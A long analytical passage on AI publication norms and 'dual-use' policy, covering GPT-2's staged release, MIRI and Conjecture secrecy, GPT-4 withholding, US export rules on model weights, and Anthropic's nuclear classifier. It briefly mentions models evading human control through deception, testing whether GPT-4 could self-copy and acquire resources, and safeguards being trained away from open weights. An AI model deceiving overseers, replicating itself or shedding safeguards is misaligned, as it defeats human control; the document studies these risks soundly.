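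OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is limited evidence about the model's safety because the public had only had access to the smaller versions, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know about every threat. OpenAI would have reported the same finding if the model was harmless, or if it was dangerous and delaying its release had prevented misuse.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since the summer, but it finished the staged release to give the field one complete test case. By then the exercise was probably more useful as a precedent than as protection. OpenAI also joined a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research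 groups. The project aimed to draft questions for scientists to ask before publishing and possible frameworks for making publication decisions.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The argument over GPT-2 led Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) to work out, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, when publishing research reduces misuse and when it increases it. They noted that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" is the security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of two Brown University master's students who replicated GPT-2 and published their version complained that OpenAI was waiting several months, while security researchers often wait only about one.

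The comparison with software flaws fails because GPT-2 exploited people's habit of assuming that a person wrote what they are reading, which nobody could patch. A software maker can often write a fix in weeks and send it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. That fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody would want to remove.

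Their framework compares how much a publication adds to what attackers can do with how much it adds to what defenders can do. For attackers, two things matter:

- Whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another.
- Whether they can use it, which depends on their skill and resources and on how much the publication leaves out.

The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The benefit to defenders depends on the same two considerations and on several others, such as how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. In some fields publication does almost nothing for defenders; for example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone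 build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers decide whether to publish by asking what decision they would want the whole field to make. This would exclude the argument, which researchers often make, that holding a paper back is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. If that argument were allowed, every laboratory could use it to justify publishing. OpenAI did not follow this rule in May 2019, when it considered likely publication by others in deciding to release the 345-million-parameter model. I think most laboratories would find the rule hard to keep, since one that follows it alone gives up the benefits of publishing while the information spreads anyway.

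OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 does fairly well under this framework. It published the paper, which is most useful to experts, and held back the weights, which are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. A spammer is in the Goldilocks zone, able to use the weights but not to produce them, while a state with its own AI researchers probably isn't. Defences were poor, so a delay was reasonable even though nobody knew how much harm it would prevent.

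A team at the University of Washington weighed the same considerations differently. It built a model called Grover to write fake news, and published the code so that others could prepare defences. Grover was also useful for detecting its own output. But when the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch, which is a reason not to give everyone the detector.

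Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only deliberate misuse and leave out the general benefits of science, which may outweigh the harm. They also advise judging a whole line of research instead of a single paper. Critics had said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful in a disinformation campaign, but later models soon began to fix that. The advice is sound, but it makes many more results look hazardous, because most lines of AI research could eventually lead to something harmful.

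### When faster progress is the hazard

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had restricted publication of its own research three months before GPT-2. MIRI works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Under a policy that MIRI (2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default", it would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

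MIRI was concerned that theory meant to make AI safe might also make it more capable. It compared alignment research to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer, makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so alignment research of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot identify a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

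Some of MIRI's reasons for withholding research had nothing to do with hazards. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and its researchers reported thinking more freely in private, where they didn't have to consider an idea's consequences before exploring it. MIRI also believed that its results so far were of little use to other AI researchers. That belief is in some tension with the fear that the results were dangerous. Both could be true if the danger lies in what an idea leads to five or ten years later, but outsiders couldn't check that.

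The AI safety company Conjecture turned a similar worry into internal rules with its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covered only information that could directly advance artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and expressly excluded information that would merely be bad publicity. It presumed that code, techniques and theories for training networks faster were hazardous. It also presumed that it was hazardous to let outsiders know Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a published technique for faster training, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

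The policy had three levels of secrecy:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list could know.
- **Private:** members of certain groups could know, such as the whole company or part of the alignment community.
- **Public:** anyone could know.

The project's leader set the level together with the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy. Leahy had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. A secret project could become private only if Leahy and every member agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Leahy could veto new members of a secret project. He also judged whether a leak was intentional, unless he was the suspect, in which case a colleague would judge. The company would dismiss anyone found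 to have leaked intentionally.

Keeping the lists short reduces the risk of a leak. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only about 21%. But Conjecture's rules leaned heavily towards secrecy, because each new member of a project could block its release. Conjecture also made secrecy the default for any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities, and its secrets, unlike classified documents, had no end date.

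Neither policy fits Shevlane and Dafoe's main framework, because there is no attacker. In an appendix, they suggest replacing the attacker with someone who uses the research carelessly. Under that version, Conjecture had a good case for withholding code that trains networks faster, because any developer with enough chips could use the code at once, and it would do little to help anyone make the resulting models safer. MIRI's case is less clear, because if few people could use its theory, publishing it would have done little harm or good in the short run.

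The policies are harder to defend for the field as a whole, because if every safety group kept its results to itself, they would repeat one another's work and miss one another's mistakes. MIRI acknowledged the risk of duplicated work. It also expected more difficulty attracting recruits and donors and getting scientific criticism, and thought it would have to bear most of these problems in full.

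### Competition as a stated reason

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was built, and the training method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

The details OpenAI did publish were fairly general. It said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI also showed that it had predicted the model's final error rate from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It gave the general form of the equation, but plotted computing power on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. A competitor could therefore learn that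 such predictions work (an "idea" in Bostrom's terms), but not how much computing power GPT-4 had needed ("data").

In Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding research. He expected this to change as models became able to do a great deal of harm, and said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in the past. Speaking at Stanford in April, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), he said that secrecy goes through phases. He placed the field in "the competitive phase" and expected safety to become the obvious reason later.

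Some people suspected a third motive, which was to avoid legal liability. Language models learn from huge collections of text that probably include copyrighted work, and several companies were already facing lawsuits over image generators. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI regarded training data as technology and withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when the reporter asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data.

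The misuse argument for this secrecy is weak, at least for the model's size and the make-up of its data. Knowing the number of parameters does not help a fraudster. Rebuilding GPT-4 from a full description would have required an enormous amount of computing power, so those who could have benefited from one were mostly well-funded companies and states. The missing information would also have been useful to defenders. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose training might not have included snow.

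OpenAI had a better safety argument in the same report, based on what it called "acceleration risk", the danger that AI companies race one another, lower their safety standards and develop powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also hired forecasters, who predicted that delaying a further six months and announcing the launch more quietly would reduce the risk. Those two measures concern the launch, not the secrecy of technical details, but if racing is the danger, withholding a training method from competitors could plausibly help.

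Google DeepMind's publication rules are known mainly through its current and former scientists. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven of them, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The aim was to prevent competitors from benefiting. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

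The embargo was shorter than the GPT-2 delay, but it was commercially motivated, and the framework offers little guidance on papers that would help only a competitor. The framework does apply to studies that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, which also reportedly became harder to publish. Such weaknesses resemble software flaws, and because Google can often fix its own products centrally, the usual practice in computer security would be to repair the flaw and then publish. A delay of some months might be justified while engineers work on a fix. Suppressing the paper after that would mainly spare the company embarrassment, which the executive order forbids as a reason for classifying government information.

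MIRI's prediction about recruits may have come true at DeepMind. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires by major AI laboratories across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, according to figures Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to recruits. The only evidence is that the rules and the fall in hiring share came at about the same time, and staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale.

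### Why hazardous results and valuable results coincide

OpenAI's fear in 2019 applied to a limited set of results, which included better ways of generating fake news but not better ways of scheduling chips. MIRI and Conjecture had a much broader worry, that AI would advance too quickly. On that view, any result that makes models more capable or cheaper to train is hazardous, because it brings the next advance closer.

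Those are also the results that an AI company can profit from. A commercial laboratory could use Conjecture's list of presumptive hazards, which includes faster code, new techniques and the theories behind them, almost unchanged as a list of what to keep from competitors. Most would probably qualify as trade secrets if the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Even the fact that a company uses a certain published technique has commercial value, because rivals can learn from it which papers are worth their time.

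Some information is dangerous or commercially valuable but not both. Instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon may be dangerous and have no market value, while customer lists and pricing plans are valuable but not considered a danger to the public. For research on making models better, however, which is most of what these laboratories withhold, the two categories are nearly the same. An outsider therefore cannot infer a laboratory's motive from what it withholds. The outsider also cannot easily check a claim of danger, because the evidence is usually part of the secret.

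One reply is that the motive doesn't matter. A method that a company hides for profit is as unavailable to a careless developer or a hostile state as one it hides out of conscience. Commercial secrecy may even last longer, because the company has a financial reason to pay for security. Shevlane and Dafoe lend this reply some support. They point out that many people can rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside AI research could have had the original insight, so withholding it may keep it from many people.

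This argument is partly right, but commercial secrecy protects the public only while the company's interests match the public's. A company that hides a faster training method still uses it, so AI continues to advance, but fewer people control it. Sutskever himself said the main reason for openness was to prevent the concentration of power. The company will also want to sell what it builds. OpenAI's own study found that GPT-4's most likely international effect was to increase demand for competing products in other countries, and keeping the architecture secret does not prevent that. Finally, a company has a commercial reason to hide its products' weaknesses, which other people may need to know about to protect themselves.

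An embargo on papers also does less to keep research secret when staff move between companies, because they remember what they learned. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's figures. An embargo may therefore slow down academics and small companies more than the large competitors it is aimed at.

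### Evidence about motives

How a laboratory treats withheld material is better evidence of its motive than the material itself, which looks much the same under either motive. A laboratory worried about public danger has good reason to let outside experts examine the danger under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, giving four research institutions the unreleased full model to study and saying that their findings could change its plans. It also gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The centre found that the early versions could not do so effectively, but it could not train them further for the task. It also never had the final version, which OpenAI said had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' limitations.

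This access is evidence that OpenAI took the model's dangers seriously. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI withheld the architecture, because the centre could test what GPT-4 did without learning how OpenAI had built it. OpenAI did plan to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

A company's behaviour after competitors catch up also gives some evidence, though limited, of why it withheld research. A commercial secret loses most of its value when rivals have the same thing, so a company with only a commercial motive then loses little by publishing. In January 2025, after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness and favoured publishing more research, according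 to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). His position fits a commercial motive, but it also fits a fear of misuse, because withholding something protects nobody once anyone can download an equivalent. It fits a fear of racing less well, since a strong new competitor makes a race more likely.

Commercial motives and concern about misuse are easier to tell apart when a few rivals have privately caught up but the public has not. The secret then has little commercial value, but a criminal would still gain from it. A laboratory that keeps withholding it, and perhaps asks its rivals to do the same, is probably worried about misuse. If it publishes as soon as its own product has a secure lead, misuse was probably never its concern.

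An organisation's safety reasons for secrecy are also easier to believe when the secrecy hurts its own interests. MIRI had no product to protect and expected its policy to make fundraising harder, so it is easy to believe that its stated fear was sincere, whether or not it was correct. OpenAI probably lost some of its lead by spending six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, which counts in its favour, but hiding the architecture did it little commercial harm. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish its products' weaknesses counts against it, because a company concerned about users would want the people at risk to know about a flaw, at least once there was a fix.

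Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy about GPT-4. But she told The Verge that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions, and she wanted independent third parties to have a larger role in judging the risks and whether to release a model. OpenAI's plan to consult outsiders was a small step in that direction, though OpenAI would presumably have chosen them itself.

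## The term "dual-use" in US rules on AI models, 2023 to 2025

While the laboratories were deciding for themselves what to withhold, the US government began writing rules for the most powerful AI models, which it called "dual-use". The rules drew on two earlier meanings of the term, civil and military use in export law and dual-use research of concern (DURC) in the life sciences. The government then used the term for AI models in export law, where control ends once something is public.

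### The definition in the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from the raw data itself (for example by predicting the next word) instead of from examples that people have labelled.
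- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such dangers. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. This is sensible because users often find ways around safeguards.

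The wording resembles export law in some places and DURC policy in others, though this doesn't prove that the drafters copied from either.

| Part of the definition | Nearest earlier meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to a model | Export law | Export rules classify items, while DURC policy reviews research |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Both | Export law covers such weapons, and DURC policy is partly about biological ones |
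| Cyberattacks | Export law | Armed forces use them |
| Danger to public health or safety | DURC | The DURC definition covers the same interest |
| Someone could "easily" modify the model | DURC | DURC covers results that people could misapply directly |
| Danger to the national economy | Export law, loosely | US export policy also aims to preserve technological leadership |
| Evading human control | Neither | The harm may need no human misuser |

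The order also required companies to report on such models and on large computing clusters. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to clusters in a single data centre, with fast connections between their machines, that had a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, or about five weeks at a third of that speed.

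These thresholds determined who had to report and were not part of the definition. A developer could calculate before training whether a model would exceed them, but dangerous abilities might become apparent only afterwards. The threshold for biological data was the part of the order most like a DURC list, because it singled out a subject and was set at a thousandth of the computing power of the general threshold.

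### What NTIA concluded about open weights

The definition covered both open and closed models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone could download. NTIA observed that companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral had released weights, though not always for their most advanced models.

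In the report's *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk (the extra risk from making weights widely available) to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to choose indicators for each specific risk, decide in advance what level would call for action, and prepare possible responses.

NTIA emphasized what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Closed models give the government some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Restrictions work best during that interval, because it may be impossible to stop people from using the ability once the weights are released.

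This argument for waiting is reasonable if someone is monitoring the risks. NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of them or respond to them effectively, so its advice depended on an ability the government still had to build.

The agency also criticised the order's definition. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too small to qualify, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. As training methods improve, any fixed size threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to cover. NTIA thought counts of parameters or operations could serve as a first filter, but wanted the government to also consider training data, tested abilities and the number of people with access.

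NTIA suggested that export law might provide the authority for restrictions if they ever became necessary, though it did not examine the legal question in detail. It noted that the restrictions' effect would depend heavily on whether other countries adopted similar ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and ECCN 4E091

Six months later the Commerce Department did use export law, but only for closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, but it also added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of certain "closed-weight dual-use AI models".

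The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design, or others can work it out, but producing new weights takes a huge amount of computing power. A thief can also copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

The entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the bureau treated computing power as a reasonable proxy for performance. Exporting these models' weights to any country required a licence. However, companies headquartered in the United States or 18 friendly countries and territories could keep weights abroad without one if the storage site met strict security conditions and was not in Macau or a group of countries of concern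 that includes China.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, lists the conditions. The core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to sit on devices that held no other organisation's data, and the operator had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection, to prevent anyone from gradually extracting the weights.

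The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, because the bureau was controlling where the weights were stored and wanted other countries to keep benefiting from the models. A customer abroad could use a model running on an American server.

The bureau's reasons for the rule again combined both senses of dual-use. It feared that foreign armed forces, intelligence services and governments that spy on their citizens would use advanced models, and that models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The rule addressed these concerns entirely through export law.

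Three kinds of model fell outside the new entry:

- **Published models:** ECCN 4E091 did not apply to weights that the public could already get.
- **Models built on published ones:** A company could take open weights, train them further and keep the result private, within limits. Law firms gave different accounts of the limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) put it at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of those used for the most advanced open model.
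- **Weaker closed models:** A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than that of the most powerful published model.

The last exemption meant that the threshold would rise whenever somebody published a large enough model. According to WilmerHale, BIS believed that no model yet met the conditions for control, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

### The same weights before and after publication

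Suppose the rule had taken effect, and a company in California had trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations when the largest published model had used 4 × 10^25. If a manufacturer in Brazil had wanted a copy of the weights for its own servers, the Californian company would have needed a licence to send them. Officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the security of the servers.

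A month later the company posts the weights on a public website. It needs no licence to do so. The manufacturer can now download them, and so can a military laboratory in a country that the rule was meant to keep from having such models. The rule also stops covering a competitor's private model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, because a more powerful model is now public.

Publishing the weights, however, increases the risk of misuse. While the weights are private, the company can refuse a customer, watch for suspicious requests and withdraw the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that once the weights are public, the original developer cannot control who has them or how people alter them. Someone can train the safeguards away, and the company cannot recall the copies. The information hazard, as Bostrom defines it, is greatest when the legal restriction ends.

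The legal reason is the general exclusion for published material in the export regulations. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, says this exclusion reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The bureau said its treatment of open weights was consistent with its general practice. The security conditions for storage sites also stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code.

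The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and firearm files, so the bureau could have tried to add one for the weights of powerful models. That would probably have led to a constitutional challenge, and NTIA had warned that restricting open weights would need constitutional analysis.

The bureau's practical reason for the exception was that the economic and social benefits of licence-free publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The word "currently" left room for a later change, much as NTIA's report had. The essay argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic.

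That criticism is too harsh on the exemption for weaker closed models. Requiring a licence for a closed model protects nobody if anyone can download a better one. The exception for published models also weakened the control less while the best open models lagged behind the best closed ones, because the control could still cover the most capable systems.

The criticism is stronger when applied to the fear of non-experts making weapons. A foreign intelligence service might steal closed weights, but an amateur is far more likely to download open ones, which the rule did not control. The rule was better suited to what Bostrom called an enemy hazard, the risk that a rival state gains strength. Even against that risk, it relied on companies choosing to keep their best weights secret, because a company could end the export control on its own model by publishing the weights. Companies usually kept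 them secret for commercial reasons.

### What happened to the order and the rule

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, five days after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a series of earlier orders and actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The definition of a dual-use foundation model was therefore no longer part of an executive order in force, although the export rule still used the term "dual-use".

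The rule lasted a few months longer, but no company ever had to obtain a licence under ECCN 4E091. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. It told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

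The formal paperwork took much longer. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House budget office in February 2026. According to the government's earlier regulatory agenda, the rule would rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes. Having abandoned the control-list entry, the Commerce Department restricted two models in June 2026 by sending their developer a letter.

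In the same month, a new executive order on advanced AI used the term "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service still described the order as treating such systems as potential dual-use tools. The order's framework for government testing is voluntary and, as of August, exempted open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told AI companies they were considering extending the framework to these models.

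### Do language models belong under DURC?

The order and the rule both treated a model as an item. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argued that governments should instead classify research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern (DURC).

They wanted "dual-use" to require a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, so they rejected its broadest meaning, which covers anything that people could use for good or ill. That meaning would include a kitchen knife, and it would be strange to hold the knife's manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. Of the two official senses, they chose DURC for language models, which they understood as a dilemma about research with both serious risks and important benefits. They saw nothing in its definition that confined it to biology.

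They also argued that language models were within reach of small organisations and even individuals, citing Alpaca, a Stanford model whose makers called it cheap and easy to reproduce. Exploiting nuclear science for harm, by contrast, takes a determined government and rare materials that international bodies monitor. Many of the harms they feared from language models, such as fraud, phishing and disinformation, don't require a government's resources.

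This argument is more convincing for adapting a model than for training one from scratch. Alpaca started from weights that Meta had already trained. Individuals and most companies cannot carry out a training run of 10^26 operations, so the most powerful models are closer to the nuclear case until somebody publishes or steals their weights.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also considered the objection that pathogens exist in nature while AI systems are human inventions. They replied that the altered H5N1 viruses had not existed in nature either, because scientists made them for research.

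They then took seven categories of experiment from the biosecurity board NSABB and rewrote them for language models. The category of disrupting immunity became outpacing defences such as fact-checking and watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-made text). Changing the range of hosts a pathogen can infect became widening the range of people who can carry out an attack. Making a host population more susceptible became making society more dependent on AI.

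The analogies, though ingenious, lose what made the original list useful. With that list, a reviewer can ask whether a proposed project is likely to produce a particular result, such as a change in host range. But "makes attacks cheaper for more people" describes language models in general, and nearly every new model would meet several of the rewritten categories. A reviewer could not use them to pick out the few projects that need special attention, which was the purpose of a subset "of concern".

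Reviewers of a general model also have no single experiment to assess. The funder of Fouchier's H5N1 work knew in advance which dangerous question he was studying. A company that trains a language model is mostly trying to make it better at everything, and may not know until testing whether the model has become good at finding software flaws or explaining virology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged that the lack of a specific purpose makes a model's benefits harder to assess. For the same reason, its risks are at least as hard to forecast.

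The DURC test's requirement that misuse be direct is another obstacle to applying it to language models. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, distinguishes "first-order" risks, where people can use something directly for a bad purpose, from "high-order" risks, where the harm is indirect and often unintended. He puts the gene-editing tool CRISPR in the first group and large language models in the second. If he is right, language models fit the test poorly. The distinction is less clear for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

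Some AI research resembles a DURC experiment, such as training a model on data about dangerous viruses or removing a model's safeguards to measure the worst it can do. Such projects have a specific question and a foreseeable hazardous result, so a committee could review them in advance. For general models, it makes more sense to use computing power as a rough early warning and then test the finished model. The first recommendations from Grinbaum and Adomaitis are standardised tests for abuse and independent attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, which are useful but examine a model after the research has produced it.

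Grinbaum and Adomaitis conceded that a policy enforced mainly through government funding would give the state little control over privately funded developers. They also warned that strict rules could obstruct open science and burden small research teams most. They still saw symbolic and political value in the "dual-use" label because it would acknowledge how much language models affect society. In the United States, this would add a symbolic use to the two senses in which officials had already used the term.

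## Nuclear secrets and what AI models may say

Early disputes over hazardous AI research were mostly about what researchers should publish. Once companies offered language models to the public, a model's answer to a user could contain dangerous information that no one at the company had decided to release. Rules for people who release papers, documents or goods are hard to apply to a chatbot's answers.

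### A narrower meaning of "information hazards"

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks under six headings. One heading, "Information Hazards", covered three risks: a model could leak private information from its training data, correctly infer private information about someone, or leak or infer other sensitive information.

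Bostrom's concept of an information hazard includes all of this and much more, because it covers harm from any true information. Instructions for making a weapon are a standard example. The DeepMind taxonomy instead puts help with weapons under "Malicious Uses", along with scams and disinformation, because the user intends the harm. Both accounts limit information hazards to true information, since the taxonomy has a separate heading for misinformation.

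The narrower meaning suggests different remedies. Weidinger and colleagues advised tracing each risk to its origin. If a model leaks private data from its training set, the developer can redact that data. Redaction does less to stop a model from inferring something that no single document contains. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem, because a model might combine scattered public facts into something the government considers secret.

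### The filter for questions about nuclear weapons

On 21 August 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a filter for conversations with its model Claude about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and with the department's laboratories. The filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories.

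Anthropic called nuclear technology "inherently dual-use" because the same physics underlies reactors and weapons. This is close to the term's older sense of having both civil and military uses. The main obstacle to designing the filter was that the dangerous details are Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it exists. Export law had little to do with the design.

A company could easily write a filter that blocks every mention of nuclear weapons, but it would also block history essays, news and arms-control policy. To tell a student from a weapon builder, the filter's designers need to know which details would help the builder, and the law forbids telling them most of those details unless they have clearances. If the company's own physicists worked the details out, they might produce Restricted Data themselves. Testing is difficult for the same reason. When a model gives a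 detailed answer, the company can't tell whether it is right, and an official who confirmed it would be revealing a secret.

In a pilot that began in April 2024, staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that no leading model had been in such an environment before. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

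After a year of this testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Officials had written the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's staff, so the agency could convey some of its judgement about which questions were dangerous without revealing the answers.

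Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It had to protect its users' privacy as well as the government's secrets, so it couldn't send the agency real conversations to test the classifier. It used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

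In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear-weapon prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore dangerous, because the 5.2% of dangerous prompts that it missed made up 3.8% of the total.

If there were about 300 prompts, only some 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts would have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate that high. As with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text, even a much lower rate would matter in real use, because dangerous conversations are rare. Among 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and 100 dangerous ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 wrong flags and about 95 correct ones.

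Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. The testers' results are somewhat better evidence than the artificial test, although company testers may not ask questions the way a real weapon builder would.

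Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to the idea that the filter protects secrets Claude learned in training. It is weaker against the worry that a model could assemble a secret from public material, as people did before language models existed. The need for the filter depends mainly on how well Claude could do this, but the people who tested it for a year worked in a classified setting, so outsiders have to take that need largely on trust.

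No law required Anthropic to build the filter. The company planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the agency. Anthropic later cited the filter as a past project when it announced a broader partnership with the Energy Department on scientific research.

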